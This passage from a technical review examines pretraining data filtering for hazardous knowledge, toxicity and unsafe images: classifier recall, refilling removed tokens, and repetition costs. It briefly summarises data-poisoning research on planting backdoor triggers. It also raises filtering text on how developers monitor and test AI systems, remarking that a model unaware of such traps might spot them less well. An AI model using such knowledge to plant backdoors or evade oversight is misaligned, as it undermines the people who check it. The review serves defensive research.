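| Classifier (invented) | Recall | Precision | Medical share left | Harmless tokens lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 95% | 47.5% | 0.6% | 11.7% |
| Worse | 80% | 40% | 2.5% | 13.3% |

The worse classifier leaves in four times as much medical text but removes only about a seventh more harmless text. Comparing classifiers at a removal share well above the true medical share will therefore mostly show differences in forget scores. Comparing them at only one share can also hide a difference that matters at another, since the classifier that is best at removing 20% of tokens may not be best at removing 3%. Chen and colleagues, whose prompted classifier ranked first on labelled examples but last in pretraining, compared whole curves. This avoids relying on a single share but takes many more training runs.

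### Coarse labels and weak labels

Labelling individual tokens with a sparse autoencoder works for medicine, but a model's features may not separate a narrower subject as cleanly. Rathi and Radford therefore had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole documents or sentences and gave every token the label of the text around it, so even "the" counted as medical in a document about heart disease. Classifiers trained on these labels were only slightly worse at recognising medical tokens than those trained on token labels. Filtering with these classifiers still worked, though it produced slightly worse models, and the gap widened somewhat with model size. This would help a developer who can afford expert labels for documents but not for tokens.

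The team also tested poor labels from a weak labeller. A 13-million-parameter classifier labelled text it had not trained on, and a 224-million-parameter classifier learned from those labels. The larger classifier did better than the smaller one on tokens but consistently worse on documents.

One possible reason is that a token classifier learns from millions of examples. Errors on a common word can average out over its many appearances if they are not all in the same direction. A document classifier has far fewer labels, and each covers a mixture of subjects. Systematic errors would be harder to overcome with either classifier. If the weak labeller always treats a class of hazardous text as harmless, more of its labels will repeat the mistake.

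### Can a low threshold rescue a poor classifier?

Rathi and Radford argue that even a bad classifier can be an effective filter if the developer lowers its threshold until recall is very high, accepts the loss of precision and trains a large enough model. The sweep in the last section supports part of this, since strict filters came closer to the ideal as models grew. But that sweep varied the threshold of their best classifier. They didn't train models on a corpus filtered very strictly by a poor one, so the claim about bad classifiers is an extrapolation.

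A simple model illustrates what would be lost by filtering with a poor classifier. Suppose the log-odds scores for harmless text and for hazardous text each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The centres of the two curves are 3 apart for a good classifier and 1.5 apart for a poor one.

| Recall wanted | Harmless text lost, good classifier | Harmless text lost, poor classifier |
|---|---|---|
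| 90% | 4% | 41% |
| 99% | 25% | 80% |
| 99.9% | 54% | 94% |

The poor classifier can reach any recall, but at 99% it removes four-fifths of the harmless text. The corpus it leaves is also more hazardous than the good classifier's at the same recall, because the same amount of missed hazardous text is mixed with less harmless text. If 1% of the original text is hazardous, the hazardous share after filtering at 99% recall is 0.013% with the good classifier and 0.05% with the poor one. A model trained on a fixed number of tokens will therefore be trained on more hazardous ones if the poor classifier filtered its data.

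The bell curves also overstate how well the poor classifier would work. A real one may score some kinds of hazardous text, such as badly scanned pages or text in another language, as low as harmless text. Lowering the threshold won't catch that text until the filter has removed nearly everything.

### How much missed text is enough?

The case for a low threshold also depends on how much a model learns from the documents the filter misses. If a few hundred documents can teach a subject, raising recall from 98% to 99% may change nothing, because it only halves the number missed, which could still leave more than a few hundred.

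In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, with malicious documents mixed in. The number of documents needed to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off unwanted behaviour, stayed nearly constant as models and datasets grew. If hazardous knowledge behaved the same way, its effect would depend on the number of documents the filter missed rather than their share of the corpus. A filter with a fixed recall would then protect larger training runs less. If 0.022% of training tokens were hazardous, a run of 15 trillion tokens would include 3.3 billion hazardous ones, 27 times as many as a run of 550 billion.

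A backdoor is much easier to learn than a subject, though. The poisoned documents all teach one association, while the text that a hazard filter misses covers many facts, most of them perhaps only once. There is also contrary evidence from research on memorised passages. *Hubble* (2025) inserted chosen texts into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models memorised these texts less when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion, because the larger corpus diluted the texts.

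There may even be a share of hazardous text below which a model learns nothing from it. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) mixed synthetic biographies into web text and found that a model could learn almost none of them when they were too small a part of the mix, even if it had the capacity to learn them all. Past a threshold frequency, it began to learn them. This would favour very high recall, because once a filter pushed the hazardous share below the threshold, the model would learn almost nothing from what remained. But the threshold falls with model size, so a share that is safe for one model may be unsafe for a larger one. The threshold also isn't strict in ordinary training. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of models with training data indexed by the people, places and things it mentions, shows models learning some facts that occur only 1 to 10 times.

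Fine-tuning experiments give very different figures for how much text a filtered model needs to relearn what was removed. Glarou and Jaggi found that a document-filtered model with 1 billion parameters needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, perhaps two dozen articles, to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat text. Much of the difference may come from what the two teams measured. A model can quickly lower its loss on medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, but to answer a question about a virus it needs the particular fact. Question answering seems the more relevant measure for misuse risk.

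O'Brien and colleagues' models also trained on whatever the blocklist missed. If its recall on the web is near 98%, the missed text would amount to roughly 100 million tokens. Yet the model whose data was filtered with the blocklist in both stages still scored no better than guessing on the cloze questions. So a 6.9-billion-parameter model can train on a fair amount of hazardous text without learning much that this test detects. The rescue argument looks reasonable at that scale, at least for a good detector with a low threshold. It is much less secure for frontier models, which train on far more text and probably learn more from each document. This worry is largely why gradient-masking methods exist. They try to confine what a model learns from unlabelled hazardous text to a removable part of the model. As *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out, ordinary filtering gives no protection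 against the text it misses.

### Text that teaches a fact without stating it

Recall counts only text that meets the labeller's definition, but a model can also learn from text that doesn't. *Rewriting History* (2025) edited pretraining data to remove passages that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as a person and their birthplace. Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. Only removing every mention of the people or things involved stopped the learning completely, which required changing much more of the data.

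*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found something similar with Persian text. When researchers removed every sentence that named both the subject and the object of a fact, the model still scored 30.1% on facts it should not have been able to carry over from English. Removing every sentence that named the subject lowered the score to 24.4%, close to the 24.1% of the English model they started from. Removing a similar amount of text at random changed accuracy very little, so the drop came from losing the evidence rather than from shrinking the corpus. In *Under the Influence* (2026), filtering out the text that supported a set of facts reduced accuracy on them by only 3.7 points in one corpus and 3.2 in another.

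Each narrow filter in these experiments had nearly perfect recall by its own definition of what to remove. The filters failed because those definitions were too narrow. Lowering the threshold on a classifier trained with such a definition would help only to the extent that it also caught the surrounding text. This may be why wide filters with poor precision do so well on forget scores. Many of their false positives are pages that mention the relevant viruses and techniques without describing anything dangerous.

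Image generators show a more extreme version of this. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models trained only on images that a safety filter had not labelled unsafe still produced unsafe images, 15.3% of the time in one case. The result held for several filters, so missed images probably don't explain all of it, although filters can share blind spots. A model that has learned about bodies and poses separately can combine them. Filtering seems to work better on factual knowledge, which is harder to assemble from parts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes from the work so far that filtering whole fields of science or engineering can build durable safeguards, while filtering niche scientific topics or simple tendencies such as toxicity does not. A developer who wants to remove only a niche topic may therefore have to label some of the surrounding field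 as hazardous too, and accept the loss in the near domain.

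## What replaces the removed tokens, and does it move the curve?

A stricter filter leaves less text to train on, but the token budget stays the same, so the developer has to replace the removed tokens. This replacement is a second change to the data. When a model trained on strictly filtered data scores lower than one trained on loosely filtered data, the difference may come from what the filter removed, what replaced it, or both.

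### Five ways to fill the gap

| Rule | What the filtered model trains on | What changes besides the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Draw on a larger pool | New documents that pass the same filter | Almost nothing, if they come from the same sources |
| Repeat the remaining text | Some or all documents more than once | There are fewer distinct documents |
| Add approved documents from the same field | Flagged documents that a second check cleared | The near domain keeps a larger place in the corpus |
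| Mask tokens in place | The original text, with no training on the flagged tokens | The model learns from fewer tokens for the same compute |
| Train on fewer tokens | Whatever the filter leaves | The model gets less training |

Chen and colleagues used the first rule but matched the number of examples rather than tokens. If an example is a whole document and hazardous documents are longer than average, the filtered model trains on slightly less text. For instance, if the filter removes 5% of documents and these are twice the average length, the remaining documents are about 5% shorter than the original average, so an equal number of them contains about 5% fewer tokens. If the examples were fixed-length pieces of text, the token counts matched too.

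O'Brien and colleagues made up for the removed text in two ways. In the main stage, they trained the filtered models on the remaining web text for slightly more than one pass. In annealing, they replaced the documents removed for the blocklist–classifier model with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, to keep scientific text about as common as before.

Rathi and Radford masked tokens in place. If a filter masks 20% of tokens, the model still processes every token but learns to predict only 80% of them. Matching the unfiltered model's number of predicted tokens would take 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the compute. A compute-optimal model trains on about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 10 billion tokens for the 521-million-parameter models in their sweep. At the strictest setting, these models learn to predict only 5 billion. Strict filters raised the loss on non-medical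 text, and some of that rise may be due to less training.

Rathi and Radford's comparison with document filtering also depends on what replaces the removed text, and they don't specify whether or how the removed documents were replaced. If the document-filtered models received fresh text, they had more harmless tokens to learn from, and token filtering still did better.

Training on fewer tokens is the simplest rule, but its results are the hardest to interpret because each point on the curve comes from a model with a different amount of training. A strict filter will therefore appear to reduce capability even if it removes nothing useful.

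The refill can also change the forget score, because it contains hazardous text that the filter missed. If a filter halves the pool, the model sees each missed document twice when the remaining data is repeated, or twice as many missed documents once each when the refill comes from a larger pool. The model probably learns fewer hazardous facts from repetition but learns them more firmly, and it isn't obvious which is worse.

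### Counting the repeats

Let the pool contain *P* tokens and the budget be *B* tokens. A filter that removes a share *f* of the tokens leaves *P*(1 − *f*), so the number of passes, or epochs, through the remaining text is

epochs = B / (P(1 − f))

Repetition starts once *f* exceeds 1 − *B*/*P*, which is about 98% for DataComp-LM's large pools. When pool and budget are equal, it starts as soon as the filter removes anything, and the number of epochs is 1/(1 − *f*). Removing 8.42% then requires 1.09 epochs, so about 9% of the remaining text appears twice. Removing 50% requires two full epochs.

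The formula takes a share of tokens, but the 8.42% in O'Brien and colleagues' main stage is a share of documents. If the flagged documents were twice as long as average, the blocklist would have removed 16.8% of the tokens, and training would take 1.20 epochs.

In their annealing data, the share of tokens removed could differ substantially from the share of documents removed. Web pages average about 1,220 tokens, while documents from the academic paper collection average only 368, presumably because many are just abstracts. The blocklist flagged 9.36% of annealing documents. These would hold about 6% of the tokens if they were all academic documents of average length, and about 20% if they were all average web pages. Repeating the remaining data to restore the original token count would take 1.07 epochs in the first case and 1.26 in the second.

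### What repetition costs

The standard estimate of how repeating text affects loss comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models on subsets of a web corpus, repeating the text up to 1,500 times. One model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times. Its validation loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

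From these runs they fitted a formula that converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text:

D′ = U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

Here *U* is the number of distinct tokens and *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass. The constant 15 is their estimate of how slowly repeated text loses its value. The table applies the formula to a pool the same size as the budget.

| Tokens removed | Epochs needed | Fresh-text equivalent with repetition | Text left with no refill |
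|---|---|---|---|
| 8.42% | 1.09 | over 99.9% of budget | 91.6% |
| 20% | 1.25 | 99.8% | 80% |
| 50% | 2 | 98.4% | 50% |
| 75% | 4 | 93.0% | 25% |
| 90% | 10 | 77.7% | 10% |

When up to 50% of tokens are removed, the strictest setting in Rathi and Radford's sweep, repeating the remaining data should reduce performance very little, whereas not replacing the removed tokens reduces it far more.

More recent work has found conditions in which the formula is too optimistic. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million parameters repeatedly on only 200 million tokens. After enough passes their loss began to rise, whereas in the formula it only levels off. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen such runs and excluded most of them from the fit. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a separate penalty for overfitting, which increases with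 more repeats, larger models and smaller datasets. Strong weight decay, a training setting that keeps parameters small, reduced the overfitting by about 70%.

*MiniMax-01* (2025), a technical report on a large language model, found that low-quality text became substantially less useful after more than two epochs, while high-quality text remained useful for four. A hazard filter doesn't select for quality, so it leaves a mixture of both.

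This should not worry a developer who removes a tenth of a large corpus. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* reports that a filtered dataset can do worse than one pass over the larger original, but only once it has fewer distinct tokens than a compute-optimal run would use. At 20 tokens per parameter, that would be about 137 billion tokens for O'Brien and colleagues' 6.86-billion-parameter models, so a filter could remove 73% of their main-stage corpus before reaching that point.

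### How repetition bends the strict end

Repeating the remaining data does almost no harm at loose filter settings but more at strict ones, so it can bend the curve regardless of what the filter removed. The retain score falls faster toward the strict end because the model trains on the same documents more times. The forget score may fall too, since a weaker model answers fewer questions correctly on any topic, and this can look like extra safety.

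Two developers can therefore get different curves from the same filter. Suppose both remove 90% of their tokens. If the first developer's unfiltered pool equals its training budget, its model needs ten epochs on the remaining text, which is equivalent to training on fresh text for 78% of the budget. If the second developer's pool is ten times its budget, its model needs only one epoch. The first developer's curve will drop more steeply at the end, and a reader might wrongly blame the classifier for the difference.

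*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), an older study of image-text models, shows that the effect can be large enough to reverse which dataset is better. It compared an unfiltered pool of 128 million image-caption pairs with the tenth of it that a popular quality filter kept. After training on 128 million samples, the filtered model led by 7.5 percentage points in average accuracy. Beyond about 450 million samples, when the filtered model had seen each pair about 35 times, the unfiltered model was ahead. The best filter also changed with the length of the run, from the strictest in the shortest runs to the loosest in the longest. Language models rarely repeat their data 35 times, so the reversal may not carry over to them, but the dependence on training budget does.

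That dependence is a problem for anyone who traces a curve with small models to choose a setting for a large one. A pilot run of 10 billion tokens can use a 500-billion-token pool without any repetition, even if the filter removes 95% of it. A full run of 550 billion tokens on the same pool needs 2.2 epochs when the filter removes only half. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) makes this point about small experiments that compare data mixtures, where the number of repeats changes with the token budget and itself affects the loss. One remedy is to shrink the pilot's pool in proportion to its budget, so both runs repeat their data equally often.

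### Removing the same share at random

A third model can separate the effect of the filter from the effect of the refill. To train it, the developer removes the same share of the corpus at random, refills it by the same rule and uses the same training recipe. For example, if a filter takes out half the tokens and the developer repeats the rest, the third model trains on a random half of the corpus, repeated in the same way.

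| Model | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 60% | 70% |
| Half removed at random, rest repeated | 58% | 68% |
| Half removed by the filter, rest repeated | 40% | 65% |

The filter seems to lower the forget score by 20 points and the retain score by 5 compared with the unfiltered model, and by 18 and 3 compared with the random-removal model. The two-point difference in each score comes from having half as many distinct documents, which a developer with a larger pool could avoid.

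Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments serve as a version of this control without a hazard filter, because their smaller datasets were subsets of the larger ones. On 19 language tasks, models trained for four passes over a quarter of the data did about as well as models trained on all of it. If a filter removes less than three quarters of the data, the random-removal model should therefore have nearly the same general scores as the unfiltered one.

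Forget scores may be more sensitive, because they can depend on facts that appear in very few documents. If a fact appears in only one document, removing half the corpus at random has a 50% chance of deleting it. If it appears in five, the chance of losing all five is about 3%. Losing such facts would barely change average loss, but it could lower scores on a test of obscure virology questions.

The random removal should match the filter in the share of tokens removed as well as the number of documents, and preferably in the mix of sources and lengths. A sample of ordinary web pages wouldn't match a filter that mostly removes scientific papers. With masking, the random tokens should come in runs as long as the flagged runs, because hiding every fifth word damages a sentence differently from hiding one phrase.

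This control adds little under the first refill rule, because randomly removing documents from a large pool and replacing them with new ones from the same pool just produces another random sample. Chen and colleagues' unfiltered models therefore serve almost as well as random-removal models, apart from any difference in document length. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model is a less exact comparison, but at 1.09 epochs, repetition can't explain much of the nearly ten-point drop in the forget score.

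The fine-tuning experiment with the Bergson library and the study of Persian facts both included random removal as a control, and it had very little effect compared with removing chosen text. The choice of text therefore seems to matter much more than the amount, at least at the fractions removed in those experiments.

Rathi and Radford's comparison of classifiers that removed the same share of tokens controls for the refill in another way. All the models lost the same amount of training signal, so this loss can't explain why good and bad classifiers gave different results. Their label-flipping experiment is less useful here because the share of tokens removed changed along with the error rate.

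*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) runs nearly the same test for quality filters, comparing German models trained repeatedly on a filtered subset with a model trained on a random selection of new text. The filtered models kept a significant lead well beyond four epochs. Because the random model didn't repeat its data, the comparison varies both how the text was selected and what replaced the removed tokens. But repetition should have put the filtered models at a disadvantage, which makes the result stronger. However, the result applies to filters that keep the best text, and a hazard filter has no such advantage to offset the repetition.

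### Could the replacement documents explain the higher general scores?

The third refill rule makes one of O'Brien and colleagues' results harder to interpret. Their two models that used the classifier during annealing had higher retain averages than all the others, including the unfiltered model. One hypothesis is that the replacement documents raised these averages and the filtering did not.

The blocklist flagged 9.36% of annealing documents, which the classifier split into 4.40% approved and 4.96% rejected. If each rejected document was replaced by one approved document, approved documents made up 9.36% of the final mixture, compared with none under the blocklist alone. Switching from the blocklist to the classifier therefore kept some harmless science that the blocklist would have removed, and added a slightly larger amount of the same kind. The comparison can't separate the benefit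 of a more precise filter from the benefit of the extra science.

The extra documents plausibly explain why these models did better on MMLU than the ones with the blocklist in annealing, since MMLU includes biology. They explain the lead over the unfiltered model less well, because that lead came almost entirely from LAMBADA, the last-word test, and more biology shouldn't make a model much better at finishing a story. Annealing lowered every model's LAMBADA score, perhaps because much of the new material was short exercises and abstracts. If many of the replacements were full web pages, they might have helped by keeping more continuous prose in the mixture. This is speculation, and chance alone may explain the difference.

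There is better evidence that added text can change scores on particular tasks. When Muennighoff and colleagues replaced part of their natural-language data with Python code, scores on two of the 19 tasks jumped once the data included any code. They suggest that models learn from code to keep track of information over long stretches of text.

Added text can raise the forget score too. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the weapons-related papers with false information, then mixed the rewritten papers into the annealing data of filtered models. They hoped to suppress biothreat knowledge further, but the false papers often raised scores on the biothreat questions. The researchers suspect that the biological language in the papers helped the models guess from the wording of the answers. A developer who refills with approved biology text could see a similar effect even if every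 replacement document is harmless.

Testing the hypothesis about general scores would take fairly little compute. A developer could leave the hazardous documents in the annealing data, replace a random 4.96% of the documents with approved biology, and compare the result with the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues released a pre-annealing checkpoint of their unfiltered model, so each run would only need to cover the last 50 billion tokens, which takes about 1,400 GPU-hours.

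## Does removing more always make a model safer?

The forget domains so far have been bodies of knowledge, such as virology or medicine. Developers also filter pretraining data to change a model's tendencies, for instance so that it writes fewer insults or draws fewer violent images. A model usually can't describe a laboratory method it has never read about, but it can build an insult from words it learned in harmless sentences. It may also need to recognize insults to avoid writing them. Removing more text could therefore make a model safer in one way and less safe in another.

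### Early filters for toxic language

In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), Ngo, Raterink and colleagues used an unfiltered language model to find hateful documents. They wrote four short statements of the views they wanted to remove, added each one to the opening of a document, and measured the likelihood the model assigned to it there. A high likelihood suggests that the document expresses similar views. After a blocklist had removed slurs and explicit content, they removed every document with a log-likelihood above −4.0 for any statement. The final dataset was 3.7% smaller than the original.

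Human evaluators judged 9.43% of the documents proposed for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.66% of those proposed for keeping. The filter's recall, by the earlier formulas, would be about 35% if the documents proposed for removal were 3.7% of the corpus, or 61% if they were the highest-scoring tenth.

The team then trained models with 355 million parameters and scored their output with Perspective API, a widely used classifier trained on online comments. Its scores, from 0 to 1, estimate the probability that a text is toxic.

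| Training data | Maximum toxicity | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.93 | 67.99% |
| Blocklist | 0.88 | 62.19% |
| Blocklist and one statement | 0.75 to 0.84 | 67.10% to 69.13% |
| Blocklist and all four statements | 0.78 | 67.54% |

At the same threshold, a filter that uses all four statements removes everything that a filter using only one of them would. Yet two of the four single-statement models had lower maximum toxicity than the model filtered with all four. The differences are small and may be due to chance, but they are no evidence that the extra removal helped.

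In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used Perspective API to score the documents in C4, a large collection of web pages. They filtered the documents at three score thresholds and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on what remained at each. The toxicity columns below give the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scores above 0.5.

| Threshold | Documents removed | Toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity, harmless prompts | Toxicity, no prompt | Loss on least toxic text | Loss on most toxic text |
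|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 87% | 44% | 16% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 15% | 63% | 28% | 9% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 56% | 20% | 11% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 78% | 41% | 17% | 4% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The loosest filter achieved about half of the total reduction in toxicity on toxic prompts while barely worsening the model's performance on the least toxic text. The model trained with the strictest filter predicted C4 text only about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size, and its LAMBADA accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Only 0.6% of C4 documents had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, meaning they were more likely toxic than not, and even the loosest filter removed about 25 times that many.

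The strict end of this curve is also hard to trust because Perspective API both filtered the training data and scored the models' output. Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic on average. But after strong detoxification, they rated as harmless most of the outputs that had very high toxicity scores. Of the continuations that scored above 0.5 from the model with the strictest filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay", so some of the remaining measured toxicity was classifier error.

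The same error affected what the models learned. Filtering raised the loss more on text about actresses than on text about male actors, and more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in White-aligned English. Text by and about minority groups is the near domain here, because the classifier tends to confuse it with the target.

### Losing the ability to recognise toxicity

A model that moderates comments has to identify toxic language, and some methods of making a model behave better rely on the same ability. Welbl and colleagues trained a small toxicity classifier on their models' internal representations. Its F1 score was 0.78 with the unfiltered model and 0.73 with the model trained on data filtered at a threshold of 0.05.

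Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found a similar trade-off in 1.5-billion-parameter models across five filter thresholds. As the filter became stricter, the models generated less toxic text and became worse at identifying it. General question answering also declined.

| Threshold | Share of training data removed | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
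| 0.95 | 2% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 5% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 14% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 24% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 39% | −2.7% |

Longpre and colleagues note that the decline in question answering may come from having less training data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because an inverse filter that removed the 8% of the data with the lowest toxicity scores raised the average by 1.7%. Inverse filtering also produced the best toxicity identification on every dataset they tested. The team fine-tuned each model on labelled examples before testing it, so the toxicity-filtered models did worse even after being trained directly on the task.

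Removing harmless text can make a model's output more toxic. When Longpre and colleagues left Wikipedia out of a different corpus, toxic generation rose by 4.2%, even though Wikipedia was only about 2% of the data. Leaving out books lowered toxic generation by 6.2% but made the model slightly worse at identifying toxicity.

The two sweeps are hard to compare, although both used Perspective API on versions of C4. A threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of the data in the later study, by Longpre and colleagues, but only 0.6% of documents reached that score in the earlier one. Longpre and colleagues kept pages that the standard version of C4 leaves out because they contain words from a list of obscenities. Toxic documents in their corpus were also about 2.5 times as long as average, so if the 24% counts tokens, it would be about a tenth of documents, which is still far more than 0.6%. The rest of the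 gap may come from how each team scored long pages.

### Does filtering still help after detoxification?

If filtering weakens recognition, a filtered model might look safer at first but respond less well to later safety measures. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) examined this by varying the share of toxic data in pretraining and then applying detoxification. *Safety Pretraining*, by Maini and colleagues, compares filtering alone with filtering plus rewritten data. Rewriting can keep a sensitive subject in the corpus while changing how it is presented. Rathi and Radford cite both papers, and Longpre and colleagues, as evidence that training on less toxic text makes models harder to align on toxic queries.

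Welbl and colleagues' results show that this doesn't always cancel the benefit of filtering. They tried two ways to reduce toxicity in their trained models. One uses a classifier that reads the model's representations to steer it away from toxic text. The other generates up to four continuations and uses a separate classifier to pick an acceptable one. The figures are for toxic prompts.

| Model | No further measure | Steering | Screening | Both |
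|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 87% | 76% | 31% | 23% |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 41% | 37% | 8% | 8% |

The filtered model was safer in every column. Steering is the measure that poor recognition should weaken, and on these prompts it was slightly less effective for the filtered model, lowering toxicity by about a tenth, compared with about an eighth for the other model. On harmless prompts, it worked about equally well for both.

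Screening the unfiltered model's output may be an easier option than filtering its training data. In the table, screening reduced toxicity to 31%, lower than the strictest filter achieved alone, and left the training data intact. A developer who controls access to the model may prefer this approach, but one who releases the weights can't rely on it.

### Unsafe images without unsafe training images

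*No Safe Dose*, cited earlier, found that image generators trained only on apparently safe images still produced unsafe ones. The researchers varied the share of unsafe images in the training data from 0% to 9.6% and trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on each version. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them written to elicit unsafe images.

| Unsafe training images | Unsafe output after pretraining | Unsafe output after fine-tuning |
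|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Cleaner data made the model safer at every step, but the benefit was concentrated at the clean end. Reducing the unsafe share from 9.6% to 5% lowered unsafe output by less than a point, while going from 1.2% to zero lowered it by four. The researchers summarise the pattern with a saturating curve,

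q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16),

where *p* is the percentage of unsafe training images and *q* the percentage of unsafe outputs. The curve makes it possible to estimate what a filter's recall is worth. Suppose that 9.6% of a corpus is unsafe and that a filter removes no safe images by mistake.

| Recall | Unsafe images left | Predicted unsafe output |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.6% | 26.3% |
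| 50% | 5.0% | 25.5% |
| 90% | 1.05% | 21.5% |
| 99% | 0.11% | 17.2% |
| 100% | 0% | 16.6% |

Removing the last tenth of the unsafe images provides about half of the improvement possible from filtering, so a mediocre filter would achieve very little on such a corpus. In the toxicity sweep, the first removals had the largest effect. However, that filter removed the highest-scoring documents first, whereas the image calculation treats all unsafe images as interchangeable.

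At a fixed length of training, the proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output in a corpus of 7.94 million and 26.2% in a corpus of 1 million. The model trained on the smaller corpus also saw each image more often, but doubling the length of training on a corpus with 0.6% unsafe images barely changed the result. In the backdoor experiments of Souly and colleagues, by contrast, the number of malicious documents mattered rather than their proportion. For a target like unsafe image generation, a filter with fixed recall shouldn't become less effective just because the corpus grows.

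No filter brought unsafe output close to zero on these prompts. The researchers rebuilt the clean corpus using only images that all four classifiers labeled safe, which removed another 14.7% of it, but unsafe output was still 13.6%. With real photographs instead of synthetic images, unsafe output was 23.1%. Replacing the component that processes the prompt with one trained to suppress unsafe concepts worked better than filtering, lowering unsafe output to 13.0% with the original data and 9.6% with the clean data.

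These rates are for a model under attack. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, every version produced unsafe images about 1% of the time. Image quality measures didn't change noticeably either, so the retain axis was almost flat. The penalty for filtering seen in the toxicity studies didn't appear.

The researchers also fine-tuned every model on about 3,000 attractive images, all of which the four classifiers had judged safe. Unsafe output rose in every case (last column of the first table). The model that had never trained on a flagged image reached 25.3%, almost the same as the 5% model before fine-tuning. It was still the safest of the four, but its lead over the 9.6% model shrank from 9.8 points to 6.9. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the models better at producing realistic images in general, including unsafe ones.

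### Text about misbehaving AI

Some researchers worry that stories about AI systems deceiving or attacking people could teach a model to do the same. Tice and colleagues (January 2026) make this case in *Alignment Pretraining*, whose subtitle states that AI discourse causes "self-fulfilling (mis)alignment". Rathi and Radford list such stories as a possible target for filtering and expect their results to extend to them, but they ran no experiments to test this.

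They also list a related target for filtering, text that explains how developers test and monitor AI systems. A model that had never read about traps set for misbehaving models might be worse at spotting one. Removing this text would be a knowledge filter, so the medical results are a reasonable guide to its effects. Removing stories about rogue AI is closer to removing toxic text. The model would still learn about deception from novels and history, and it might lose examples that later training could use to show it what to avoid.

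### Refusals after a medical filter

Results from Rathi and Radford's medical models seem to contradict the toxicity studies. The team trained 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions while still answering ordinary requests. They repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions.

The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

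More refusals from a filtered model mainly protect users from bad advice, because a model that lacks the knowledge is more likely to give a fluent but wrong answer. For example, one filtered model attributed dry lips to cancer or heart disease. An unfiltered model that fails to refuse may instead give a correct answer that the developer wanted to withhold.

Rathi and Radford attribute the conflict to a difference in difficulty between the two tasks. A model whose training data contained almost no medicine can learn to refuse by separating familiar text from unfamiliar text. A model whose data was filtered for toxicity can't rely on that distinction, because it has seen most of the same words in harmless contexts.

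They tested this explanation with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Filtered models were almost as good as unfiltered ones at separating medical from non-medical text, and the gap closed as models grew. But filtered models struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. This fits the idea that filtering erases distinctions within the removed subject while leaving the subject itself recognizable. The support is incomplete because, if unfamiliarity made medical text easier to detect, the filtered models should have been better than the unfiltered ones at separating it from non-medical text, and they were slightly worse.

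The explanation accounts for the difference between the two token methods. Loss masking leaves medical words in the text the model processes, so they stay familiar, while token removal makes them unfamiliar. The document-filtered model's results are harder to explain. Some medical text passed the filter, which might make the model refuse too few health questions, but that doesn't explain why it refused so many ordinary ones. When the researchers trained the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model lagged only slightly, so part of its difficulty may have been in learning written refusals.

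I think the explanation reconciles most of the findings, but it also limits how far the medical result applies. Refusing all medical questions only requires distinguishing medicine from other subjects. A developer concerned about biological weapons may want a model that refuses to discuss making a virus more transmissible but explains how vaccines work. If the filter has removed most of virology, that distinction falls within the removed subject, where the probes did badly. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering doesn't allow fine control over several forget domains.

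It also suggests an experiment that none of these studies ran, which is to remove every use of a slur from the pretraining data. The word should then be unfamiliar to the model and easy for it to refuse, while a veiled insult in ordinary words should remain difficult to refuse.

### Which tendencies behave like knowledge?

The image study lets us compare targets within the same models. The table gives the share of all outputs judged unsafe in each category.

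| Category | 0% unsafe training images | 1.2% | 5% | 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 2.71% | 4.54% | 5.06% | 5.07% |
| Sexual content | 2.39% | 3.20% | 3.70% | 3.88% |
| Weapons and drugs | 2.92% | 3.72% | 3.72% | 3.68% |
| Hate | 0.57% | 0.45% | 0.99% | 1.21% |
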